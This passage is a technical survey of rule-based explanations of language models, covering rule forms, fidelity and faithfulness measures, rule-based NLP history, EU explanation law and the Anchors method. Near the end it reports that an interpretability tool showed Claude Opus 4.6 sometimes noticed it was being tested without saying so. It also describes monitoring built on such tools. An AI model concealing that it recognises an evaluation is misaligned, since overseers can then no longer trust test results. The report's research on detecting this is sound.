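# Rule-based explanations of language models: how they are made, how readable they are, and how faithful

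## What a rule-based explanation is and how it is judged

A rule-based explanation describes how a computer model behaves, using conditions that a person can check and the output that goes with them. Suppose a shop uses a text classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) to label customer reviews as positive or negative. One rule might be *if a review contains the word "refund", the model labels it negative*. Anyone can check a review for that word and, if it is there, use the rule to predict the model's label.

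The model contains no such sentence. Like nearly all current language systems, it is a neural network, which turns a text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in steps, using multipliers set during training. Large language models (LLMs), the much bigger networks behind chatbots, work the same way and write by predicting one piece of text after another. Somebody therefore has to produce the rule, and may get it wrong. Even a correct rule can be useless if it has forty conditions.

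### The parts of a rule

Every rule has an "if" part and a "then" part, which papers often call the antecedent and the consequent. The "if" part consists of one or more conditions, or "predicates", each true or false of a given input. Conditions can be about things other than words. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) presents rules for LLMs that receive a set of documents along with each question. Each condition in these rules is the presence or absence of a document. In the paper's invented example, the LLM recommends an unsafe treatment for Long COVID whenever "Document 123" is among its sources.

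The "then" part of that rule, "recommends an unsafe treatment", is less strictly defined than a label. It describes a property of the answer, and someone has to test whether an answer has it. Rorseth and colleagues leave this test to the user, who may use a second LLM for it. *RUBEN* (2026), which describes a tool for the same kind of system, reports that randomness in either LLM can make the rules differ from one run to the next.

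Most rules join their conditions with "and", so all of them must hold. A condition with "not" requires something to be absent. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, fitted rules to a small network that sorted newsgroup posts into four science topics. One of their rules for electronics has nine conditions. The word "used" must occur and raise the probability of the network's answer, and eight other words must be absent. The absence of "medication", for instance, helps to rule out medicine. To express "or", a rule set usually has several rules with the same "then" part, any one of which is enough.

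When an explanation has several rules, two of them may apply to the same text, or none may. Putting the rules in an ordered list solves the first problem, because the reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that fits. A default at the end, the "else", covers texts that no rule fits. However, a rule in an ordered list cannot always be read alone. The third rule, for example, means "these conditions hold, and neither of the rules above applied". For this reason, Sushil and colleagues induced a separate set of rules for each topic.

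The range of inputs a rule is claimed to cover often goes unstated. The "refund" rule might be a claim about this shop's reviews or about all English text. It might also cover only a single review and small variations of it, which would make it a local explanation; a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs of a kind. Authors differ on how many exceptions they allow within the range. Rorseth and colleagues allow none. Three documents give eight combinations, and a rule that starts "if document 2 is present" has to hold in all four that include it. They also prefer the shortest valid rule, as does *RUBEN*. If document 2 is enough alone, a rule that names documents 2 and 5 is true but needlessly narrow.

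### What symbolic explanations look like

Some explanations of language systems are symbolic without being plain if-then sentences.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Word rule | If a review contains "not" and "bad", the model labels it positive |
| Grammatical rule | If the word before "play" is a determiner ("a", "the"), the model tags "play" as a noun |
| Ordered rule list | If "used" occurs and "key", "medication" and six other words do not: electronics; else try the next rule; if none fits: not electronics |
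| Replacement rule | Change "movie" to "film", and 2% of a model's correct answers turn wrong |
| Pattern over internal features | [Canadian city] … speaks → English |
| Automaton | Start in state "even"; each letter "a" switches between "even" and "odd"; accept the text if it ends in "even" |
| Short program | reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens) |

The rules about "not bad" and "play" come from *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), whose method searches for conditions that almost guarantee a particular answer from the model. The replacement rule comes from a companion paper, *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), whose method searches for rewordings that keep a text's meaning but change the model's answer.

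*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. When a Canadian city occurs and "speaks" follows somewhere later, the next word is more likely to be "English". The first condition refers to whatever internal activity in the network represents "Canadian city", so the rule covers both Montreal and Vancouver.

An automaton is a machine with a finite set of states that reads symbols one by one and changes state by fixed rules. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) recovered such machines from trained networks. The one-line program is in RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). They designed it to mirror the operations of a transformer, the network design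 behind current LLMs. For each position in the input, the program's "flip" selects the position equally far from the other end, and "aggregate" copies the token found there, which turns "hey" into "yeh". *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) recovered RASP programs from small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks.

The main alternative to all of these is attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the most common form, which gives one number per token (a word or piece of a word). These separate scores cannot represent combinations of tokens. In Sun's example, a fact-checking model compares a claim with a piece of evidence. "Rodney" may get a high score, but no single score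 can show that the "Rodney" in the claim matches the "Rodney" in the evidence. Similarly, an attribution may rate "not" as a positive word in "not bad", and a reader who applies that score to "not good" will predict the wrong answer. A rule that requires "not" and "bad" together does not apply to "not good".

### Coverage, precision and fidelity

Coverage and precision measure how well a rule matches a model's outputs. Coverage is the share of inputs to which the rule applies. Precision is the share of those inputs on which the model does what the rule predicts.

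$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{inputs that meet the conditions}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{inputs that meet the conditions and get the predicted output}}{\text{inputs that meet the conditions}}$$

If four of ten reviews contain "refund" and the model labels three of those four negative, the rule "contains 'refund', so negative" has a coverage of 4/10, or 40%, and a precision of 3/4, or 75%. (Work that borrows from data mining calls precision "confidence".) Neither number depends on the reviews' correct labels. If the model wrongly labels a happy review negative and the rule predicts "negative", the rule's prediction counts as correct.

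Fidelity is how often an explanation and the model give the same output:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{inputs on which explanation and model agree}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

Measuring fidelity requires an output for every input, but the "refund" rule gives none for six of the ten reviews. A default rule, "otherwise positive", covers those six. The model labels five of them positive and one negative. The explanation therefore agrees with the model on three reviews covered by the "refund" rule and five covered by the default, which is 8 of 10, a fidelity of 80%. Weighting each rule's precision by the share of reviews it covers gives the same result, since 40% × 3/4 + 60% × 5/6 = 80%.

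For comparison with the 80%, the explanation "always positive", which has no conditions, agrees with the model 60% of the time because the model labels six of the ten reviews positive. When one output is much more common than the others, an explanation with no conditions can score high on plain agreement. Sushil and colleagues therefore used a different score. For each category, they combined precision with recall (the share of the model's outputs in that category that the rules catch) into an F-score, then averaged the F-scores across categories. On the ten reviews, that average is 0.79 for the "refund" rule with its default and 0.38 for "always positive". Their own rules reached 0.80. The network scored 0.82 against the correct topics, but that measures the network's accuracy rather than the rules' fidelity. Rules that copied all the network's outputs, including its mistakes, would have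 a fidelity of 1.

All of these numbers depend on the pool of inputs, so the same rule can have a precision of 75% in one pool and 20% in another. A developer might use last month's reviews as the pool, while the method in *Anchors* uses random variations of the text it explains.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

Now suppose it turns out that the review classifier has never reacted to the word "refund" at all. It labels a review negative if there is an exclamation mark in it, and positive otherwise. The ten reviews look like this:

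| Number of reviews | "refund" | "!" | Model | Rule with default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | yes | negative | negative |
| 1 | yes | no | positive | negative |
| 1 | no | yes | negative | positive |
| 5 | no | no | positive | positive |

Deleting "refund" from the first three reviews doesn't change their negative labels, but deleting the exclamation marks turns all four negative labels positive. The rule reached 80% fidelity only because customers who want their money back tend to use exclamation marks. On ten refund requests without exclamation marks, its fidelity would drop to zero.

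Real models have had quirks of this kind. When Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin added a second question mark to the questions given to a question-answering model, 3% of its previously correct answers became wrong. The model answered "How long is the Rhine?" with 1,230 km, but answered "How long is the Rhine??" with "more than 1,050,000".

What the "refund" rule lacks is faithfulness. The usual definition comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*: a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". (Some authors use "fidelity" as another word for this, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

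Low fidelity counts against faithfulness, since an explanation that yields a different output from the model's can hardly describe how the model reached its own. But even perfect agreement on every possible review seems to leave the question of faithfulness open. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) point out that two programs can sort every possible list identically using entirely different methods. They therefore reject an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found in much of the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

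Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will disagree with the model on some input. If one disagreement is enough to make an explanation unfaithful, then every explanation is unfaithful, and the label can't distinguish better ones from worse ones. They proposed asking instead how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. Suppose the review classifier also had a special routine for reviews of under five words. It would then be useful to know that the rule "exclamation mark, so negative" is faithful for nearly all reviews but fails for the very short ones.

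Nobody has settled how to measure the degree. Two common tests delete words, as above. Write $s(x)$ for the probability that the model gives to its chosen label on text $x$, and let $R$ be the words that the explanation picks out:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(\text{only } R)$$

A good explanation should score high on comprehensiveness, because the label depends on the chosen words, and low on sufficiency, because those words are enough by themselves. For example, an explanation might pick out one of the two exclamation marks in a review that ends in "!!" and is labeled negative. If only that mark is kept, the label stays negative, which is a perfect result for sufficiency. If that mark is deleted, the other one keeps the label negative, so comprehensiveness is zero, as it would be for an irrelevant word.

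Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that any two of three common measures, including these two, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that requiring faithfulness still leaves choices open, including what an explanation claims about the model. Their paper deals with attributions and selected words, but the point also applies to rules. If the rule about the shop's classifier means "whenever a review contains 'refund', the label is negative", it is right three times in four, but if it means the label is negative *because* the review contains "refund", it is wrong every time.

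Most of the explanations so far are post-hoc, meaning that someone trains a network first and explains it afterwards. One could also build a system that decides by rules from the start, so that its rules are also the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that such an explanation is faithful, and want both kinds tested in the same way. Their example is attention weights, numbers inside a network that researchers had treated as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on them.

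### Readability

Readability is how easily and correctly a person can understand a rule and use it to predict the model. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) measures it by how often people think they can predict the model, how often they are right when they think so, and how much effort it takes them. Length, order and vocabulary all affect readability. For example, "The previous word is a determiner" is easy for a linguist to understand.

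An explanation can have either readability or faithfulness and completely lack the other. Lyu and colleagues describe both extremes. A printout of all the network's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it. Asking people how they would decide and presenting their answer as the model's method would produce an explanation that they found convincing but that had nothing to do with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg think the second kind is more dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds sensible but is false.

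Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human opinion, because people who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works.

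### Inside the network

Deleting words tests a network from outside. Many later methods work on the numbers within, and they share some vocabulary.

A language model splits text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. A transformer passes these lists through a stack of attention layers and feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between positions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. Attention matches the second "Aunt" with the first and brings forward the word that followed it, "Sally". Each attention layer contains several units, called heads, that work in parallel. Feed-forward layers (also called MLP layers) then process each position separately. Every layer adds its result to a running total for the position, and the model uses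 the final total to compute a score for each possible next token. Recurrent networks, an older design, read one token at a time and update a single list of numbers, much as an automaton updates its state.

A neuron is a single number in a network's activity that researchers can read or change while the network runs. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things rather than to one concept, such as refunds or Canadian cities. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, and it spreads each concept over many of them. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly locates features in patterns of many neurons that fire together. A feature, in this sense, is a direction in the network's activity that tends to stand for one recognisable thing.

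The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second and simpler network that learns to rewrite the activity $x$ of the first as a sum:

$$x \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

Each $d_j$ is the direction of one feature, and $f_j$ is how strongly that feature is active. There are many features, but training penalises activity, so only a few are active on any one token. The autoencoder doesn't name the features, so a person or an LLM looks at texts on which a feature is active and guesses what it stands for. Friedman and colleagues consider this practice subjective and often inaccurate.

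In ablation, researchers replace part of a network's internal activity with a neutral value and see what changes, much as they might delete a word from the input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists ablation among the tests of whether an internal variable is necessary for a behaviour on a specified set of inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes how such tests can mislead in both directions. Removing a feature that the network uses may change nothing because a second route carries the same information, just as deleting one exclamation mark may change nothing if the text contains another. An edit can also change the answer through a route the network doesn't normally use, so the experimenter learns how to control the network but not how it works.

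## Why rules lost ground in language technology and why they are being tried again

### From expert systems to learned models

Programmers used rules to build AI systems long before anyone used them to explain such systems. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers wrote expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then statements and chained them together to reach a conclusion. One of the best known, MYCIN, diagnosed bacterial infections. One of its rules, slightly simplified, was that if an organism is gram-positive (a result of a standard staining test), round, and grows in chains, then it is probably streptococcus. A doctor who doubted a diagnosis could ask how MYCIN had reached it, and the program would list the rules it had used. The list was faithful because MYCIN reached its diagnoses only by applying its rules.

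Many early language systems used rules written by hand. To find people's names in a text, a programmer might write the rule that a capitalised word after "Dr" is a surname. This rule would mislabel "Pepper" in "Dr Pepper", so the programmer would add an exception, then more exceptions as other errors appeared. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, July 2026), a review of research that combines symbols with neural networks, describes the old systems as transparent but brittle and hard to scale.

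In the 1990s and 2000s the field turned to models that learn from examples. Given enough texts in which people have marked the names, a program can learn how much weight to give a capital letter or a preceding "Dr". Nobody has to anticipate exceptions such as Dr Pepper, but the program learns a set of numbers, so it can't list the reasons for its decisions as MYCIN could. Stan and colleagues write that greater accuracy often meant less interpretability, though the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, among others, disputes that this trade-off is real.

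### Industry kept its rules

Companies were slower to switch than researchers. In *Rule-based Information Extraction is Dead! Long Live Rule-based Information Extraction Systems!*, Chiticariu, Li and Reiss (2013) compared the two groups on one common task, finding names of people, companies and the like in text. They sorted 177 research papers from three leading conferences and 41 commercial products by technique.

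| | Rules only | Mixed | Machine learning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers, 2003–2012 | 3.5% | 21% | 75% |
| All commercial products, 2013 | 45% | 22% | 33% |
| Products of large vendors, 2013 | 67% | 17% | 17% |

Only six of the papers relied on rules alone, and the proportions barely changed over the ten years. Papers in the mixed category were hard to identify because researchers tended to play down their rules, calling them "dependency restrictions" or "seed dictionaries".

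These figures warrant caution. All three researchers worked at IBM, one of the large vendors whose products relied completely on rules. They classified products from analysts' reports and sales literature, without examining the software, and they counted products rather than customers. Papers also have to offer something new, so an established technique may be rare in the literature even when everybody uses it. Chiticariu and colleagues partly conceded this point. They thought the most notable reason academics had moved away from rules was a belief that rules left nothing to research, and that one should "just go ahead and write the rules".

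Their other explanation was that researchers and companies counted costs and benefits differently. Researchers scored a system against a fixed set of texts that people had labelled. Companies' needs were less uniform and changed over time. Firms disagreed about what counts as a "product" or as "revenue", and a lawyer searching a company's email cared much more about executives' names than about anyone else's. If a customer wanted full names without "Mr" or "Dr", a programmer could delete a few rules, while a learned model had to be completely retrained.

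Researchers considered writing rules tedious. Chiticariu and colleagues agreed, but replied that machine learning also involved tedious work, such as collecting labelled texts and choosing which properties of a word to give the model. In their experience, rules also ran much faster and needed less memory.

They also warned that researchers were pursuing ever more complex statistical methods that would become increasingly irrelevant to business. That prediction was badly wrong, since this research led to LLMs. They listed four drawbacks of machine learning: it needs labelled data, it needs retraining for each new domain, it takes expertise to use, and it is opaque. LLMs have removed much of the first three. Anyone can now type "list the full names, without titles" and get a usable answer without any training. Opacity has become worse, because an LLM is far larger than any name-finder of 2013.

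The argument in 2013 was about whether rules should perform language tasks, but most of the newer research has a network perform them and uses rules to describe the network. Stan and colleagues trace attempts to turn trained networks into logical rules back to the 1990s, and say they remained a niche interest while deep learning advanced.

### What attributions leave out

Interest in explaining networks grew again in the mid-2010s. Stan and colleagues point to 2016, when the European Union adopted its data protection law and DARPA, the American military research agency, launched a programme on explainable AI. Most of the popular methods that followed were attributions. One of them, LIME, comes from the same researchers as *Anchors*. LIME repeatedly deletes random words from a text, records how the model's output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights are the scores the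 user sees.

A weighted sum has a limit that better fitting can't remove. Take a model that correctly labels four one-line reviews: "good" and "not bad" as positive, "bad" and "not good" as negative. Suppose one fixed set of scores could reproduce these labels. Let $b$ be the starting score, for "good", let $n$ be what adding "not" contributes, and let $d$ be the effect of replacing "good" with "bad". A total above zero means "positive". The four labels then require

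$$b > 0, \qquad b + n + d > 0, \qquad b + n < 0, \qquad b + d < 0$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $2b + n + d > 0$, and adding the last two gives $2b + n + d < 0$. These contradict each other, so no such scores exist. LIME avoids the contradiction by computing new scores for every text, so its scores for one text can mislead a reader about another. Rules avoid it by using combinations of words as conditions.

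Attributions can also be unstable. LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same review can rank the words differently. A more basic worry is that an attribution may look sensible when there is nothing sensible to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the people's emotions, because it tested a great many spots without correcting for chance matches.

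Méloux and colleagues report that attribution methods, among others, have produced plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about language. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

Rules have this problem too. Suppose a model labels half of all reviews negative, and a program looks for one-word rules that predict this label among 5,000 words that have no connection with it. Each word occurs in five reviews. The chance that all five are negative is $(1/2)^5$, or 1 in 32, so the program would find, on average, about 156 words with a precision of 100%, all by chance. But rules are easy to test, because they predict the model's output on reviews that weren't used to find them. On a fresh batch, the precision of the 156 rules would fall to about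 50%. LIME's scores for a single review can't be tested this way because they don't predict the model's output on other reviews.

### Vague descriptions and cheap conditions

Free text is another alternative to rules, and researchers often use it to label features. A label such as "refunds and complaints" is hard to test because two people could read it and make opposite predictions. They might disagree about whether the feature should be active on "they gave me my money back within a day", which is about a refund but isn't a complaint, or on a request to exchange a pair of shoes. Someone writing a rule would have to decide what the label means, at least enough to choose between "and" and "or". Dissatisfaction with free-text labels was one motive for Friedman and colleagues' rules about attention, and other researchers have tried replacing free text with "semantic regexes", a small language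 of patterns.

LLMs have weakened the main practical objection to rules, the labour of writing them. An LLM can read a few hundred reviews and suggest dozens of candidate conditions in seconds. It can also check conditions that older software could not. The name-finding programs of 2013 used word lists, character patterns and grammatical categories. A condition such as "the customer wants their money back" was useless then, because no simple program could reliably tell whether it held. An LLM can test it on thousands of reviews, including ones that never use the word "refund".

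However, the condition now means whatever the LLM takes it to mean, which brings back some of the vagueness of free text. The run-to-run differences reported in *RUBEN* are one result. Having so many suggestions also makes the salmon problem worse, since a program that tries a hundred times as many conditions will find about a hundred times as many that seem to work by chance. Chiticariu and colleagues raised a related problem in 2013. They wanted machine learning to write extraction rules, but warned that a program with an expressive rule language might produce rule sets too complex for anyone to understand or maintain. They suggested restricting the search to rules that resemble the ones people write.

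Rules about the inside of a network also need something for their conditions to refer to. Neurons seemed unsuitable because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. In the best-known example, from an image model, one neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, so a rule beginning "if this neuron is active" would cover both. Sparse autoencoders provided features that rules can refer to instead.

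The need for a second network between rules and neurons is now disputed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. Much of that evidence came from an image model in whose last layer he and others had found almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. He re-examined the model and blames ordinary flaws in its design. He reports that 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in a model of the same size, trained on the same data, with later design improvements. He believes that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, though he offers the whole argument as a working hypothesis. If he is right, rules could refer to neurons directly.

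A clear label on a unit proves little. According to Méloux and colleagues, sparse autoencoders are among the methods that have given plausible results on random networks. A rule built from sparse autoencoder features still has to be tested to see whether the network uses those features.

### Laws that require reasons

Some of the pressure for explanations comes from European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes on its own and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as an automatic refusal of credit. The person is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) find an implied right to an explanation, because the GDPR also lets people challenge such a decision, which is difficult without knowing its grounds. They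 illustrate the stakes with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority looked for fraud with an opaque program that was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. Officials then made families repay money because of false suspicions.

For years it was unclear how much information counts as "meaningful". The EU's Court of Justice answered in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit as too poor. The Court held that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The Court also ruled that a company invoking trade secrets must show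 the disputed material to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

The ruling requires what this report calls faithfulness ("actually applied") and readability ("concise and intelligible"). A short, accurate rule could meet both requirements, but the Court did not prescribe rules. It suggested it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, for instance that the same application with €200 more monthly income would have succeeded. Stan and colleagues call symbolic methods "uniquely well-suited" to such legal requirements, a stronger claim than the judgment supports.

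The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adds a more explicit right. Under Article 86, an organisation that has used a high-risk AI system in a significant decision about someone must give that person, if they ask, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Many of these organisations rent their models and can't look inside them, so they would need methods that work from inputs and outputs alone.

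This right most likely formally applies already, but it doesn't cover many decisions yet. Prajescu and Confalonieri gave August 2027 as the starting date, but they wrote before *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable. Article 86 is in Chapter IX of the Act, and the amended *Article 113* appears to leave that chapter on the general starting date of 2 August 2026. However, Article 86 depends on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the sections that classify those uses as high-risk and regulate them now start on 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among the postponed uses. Until December 2027, people refused a loan by a computer have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

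Both laws are about decisions that seriously affect individuals, so they give companies a reason to explain a model that screens job applications but hardly any reason to explain how a chatbot summarises a novel.

### Whether this is a revival

Despite these reasons for a comeback, the number of studies that extract rules from networks does not appear to be rising, according to a review by Stan and colleagues. They examined 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 and sorted them by where they introduce symbols.

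In 79 studies (29%), researchers trained a network and then extracted rules or other symbolic descriptions from it, as Sushil and colleagues did with the newsgroup classifier. In another 71 (26%), they put knowledge into the network during training. A developer could, for example, penalise the review classifier each time it labels "not bad" as negative. In the remaining 123 (45%), they built hybrid systems, which use symbols in making the decision. A hybrid review classifier might use a network to detect whether the customer wants a refund and whether the product arrived broken, then apply written rules to those two facts.

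Activity grew faster after 2020, but the growth came from the hybrids and from studies that put knowledge into networks. This can fairly be called a revival of symbolic methods in general. According to the review, work on extracting rules from existing networks, which is the kind needed to explain nearly every LLM in use, levelled off but continued steadily.

The review's method limits what we can conclude from this. It covers all of deep learning, including image recognition and robotics. It draws only on highly ranked journals and conferences, so it misses the preprints and blog posts where much research on the insides of LLMs first appears, and it ends before Friedman, Rorseth, Huang and their colleagues published their work on rule extraction. The counts also come from a sample. A program chose 535 of 3,749 reports for closer reading and gave slightly more weight to variety within a topic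 than to how typical a report was, which could favour unusual designs. But Stan and colleagues checked whether the selection favoured particular years and found no sign of it, so the levelling-off is probably real within the journals and conferences they searched.

They attribute the growth to the complexity of modern networks, pressure from regulators, and the hope that adding symbolic reasoning will make AI systems reason better and deserve more trust. That hope is a reason to build hybrid systems, but it does little for anyone who wants to explain an existing network.

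Some of the best-equipped teams that study the insides of LLMs have meanwhile lowered their ambitions. For years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to break models into understandable components and describe fully how these work together, a description that would have lent itself to rules. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now gives priority to work that can help with safety at once or within 6 to 18 months. He wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

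One such translation method comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They start with two copies of the LLM they want to study. The first learns to turn a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and the second learns to turn the description back into numbers. Training rewards the pair when the numbers that come out are close to the ones that went in:

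$$x \;\rightarrow\; \text{description} \;\rightarrow\; \hat{x}, \qquad \text{with } \hat{x} \text{ as close to } x \text{ as possible}$$

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes registered that it was being tested without mentioning it in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported this finding with other methods. This support matters because the training explicitly rewards a description only for helping the second copy rebuild the numbers, not for being true or even understandable.

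This is a serious rival to rules, and it already works on large models, whereas the programs Huang and colleagues recovered come from small transformers trained on simple tasks. Anthropic bases some of its production monitoring tools on such translations, although Lindsey adds that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. But unlike an if-then rule, a description of what was active at one moment doesn't specify the inputs on which to expect the same behaviour, so its coverage and precision can't be calculated. Lindsey also writes that the team increasingly investigates incidents in which a model has done something harmful, and that these investigations often depend on finding out which parts of the context drove the model's decision. The answer can take the form of a rule about a single output, which an investigator can test by changing the context and running the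 model again.

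## Rules that explain a single answer

To explain a single answer, researchers usually look for a sufficient condition, a part of the input that keeps the answer the same however the rest is changed. Methods differ mainly in how many of the possible changes they cover. Some test a random sample and tolerate a few exceptions. Others test every combination, or prove that no permitted change can alter the answer.

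### Anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the best-known approximate method in *Anchors*. An anchor is a set of words from a text. As long as those words stay, the model nearly always gives the same answer. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model. *MAnchors*, a 2025 variant, aims to speed it up by storing rules and adapting them to new inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes Anchors as a widely used baseline.

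Let $x$ be the text, $f(x)$ the model's answer, and $A$ a set of words from $x$. The method generates variations $z$ of the text that keep the words in $A$ and replace some of the others with random words of the same grammatical type. The precision of $A$ is the chance that a variation gets the original answer:

$$\text{prec}(A) = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ contains } A\big)$$

Among all sets of words, the method looks for the one with the widest coverage that meets a condition on precision:

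$$\max_A \ \text{cov}(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(\text{prec}(A) \ge \tau\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Ribeiro and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95 and $\delta$ to 0.05. This value of $\tau$ allows up to 5% of variations to get a different answer. $\delta$ accounts for the risk of overestimating a rule's precision by chance, since precision is estimated from only a sample of variations.

Take their example, "This movie is not bad", which a model labels positive. Variations might include "This film is not bad", "That movie is very bad" and "This movie is not great". Suppose the method makes 100 variations for each candidate rule and gets these (invented) counts:

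| Words kept | Variations labelled positive |
|---|---|
| none | 49 |
| "movie" | 50 |
| "bad" | 51 |
| "not" | 66 |
| "not", "movie" | 65 |
| "not", "bad" | 97 |

The search starts from the empty rule and adds one word at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues keep the ten best candidates of each length, a technique called beam search. Keeping only the best candidate at each step, here "not" and then "not" with "bad", would be simpler, but the search could never undo a poor first choice. It could also miss a word that matters only in combination, because such a word can look useless by itself, as "bad" does here. Adding a word never increases coverage, so the search can also discard any candidate that already covers less than the best anchor found so far. The complete text is a useless anchor, but it is always an anchor for itself, so the search always finishes.

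A score of 97 out of 100 isn't enough to show that a rule's precision is above 95%, because a rule with a true precision of 94% would do at least that well about one time in seven. The method therefore keeps sampling until it is confident that the precision is above or below 95%. A score of 970 out of 1,000 would be enough, since a rule with a true precision of 95% would reach it less than 1% of the time.

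Testing a variation takes one run of the model, so the method avoids testing hopeless candidates this thoroughly. At each step, it takes the candidate with the best average so far and the rival that could still plausibly be better, and tests one more variation of each. It stops when the rival is very unlikely to be better by more than a set margin. In 2018, an explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

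Coverage has a less obvious meaning than precision. Ribeiro and colleagues measure it on the same artificial variations. If each unprotected word has an even chance of being replaced, any two-word rule covers about a quarter of the variations and any three-word rule about an eighth, whichever words they contain. Coverage in this sense depends only on the rule's length, not on how many real reviews contain both "not" and "bad". Mullins (2023), in *The Shape of Explanations*, argues that which rules are preferable depends on how much the user knows about the distribution of inputs.

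For tables of data, such as loan records, the method can fill in the free entries from real rows. Ribeiro and colleagues tested such rules on rows they had held back. Across three datasets and three types of model, average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%, close to what the threshold promises. Average coverage was between 1.1% and 28.6%, so a single anchor usually explains only a small corner of a model's behaviour. (They also describe a way to choose several anchors that together cover more, and a study in which people used anchors to predict a model.)

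Some answers have no short anchor. One model gave a 57% probability that a certain man earned more than $50,000, and almost any change to his record reversed the prediction. The resulting anchor had nine conditions, drawn from the twelve recorded facts about him. It was correct, but a reader could learn little from it except that the case was close.

Two anchors can also contradict each other. The sentence "The food was not good but the service was not bad" satisfies both the rule from "This movie is not bad" and the opposite rule from "This movie is not good". Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely because every anchor has high precision, but that precision is measured on variations of one sentence and is not guaranteed in longer texts.

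### Which words Anchors picks

An explanation of a network is hard to check when nobody knows what the network does, so Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, ran Anchors on models whose workings they knew. The models all represented a text as word counts, with extra weight for rare words, and ignored word order. The paper studied the default version of the published software, which has a one-half chance of replacing each word not held fixed with the meaningless token "UNK".

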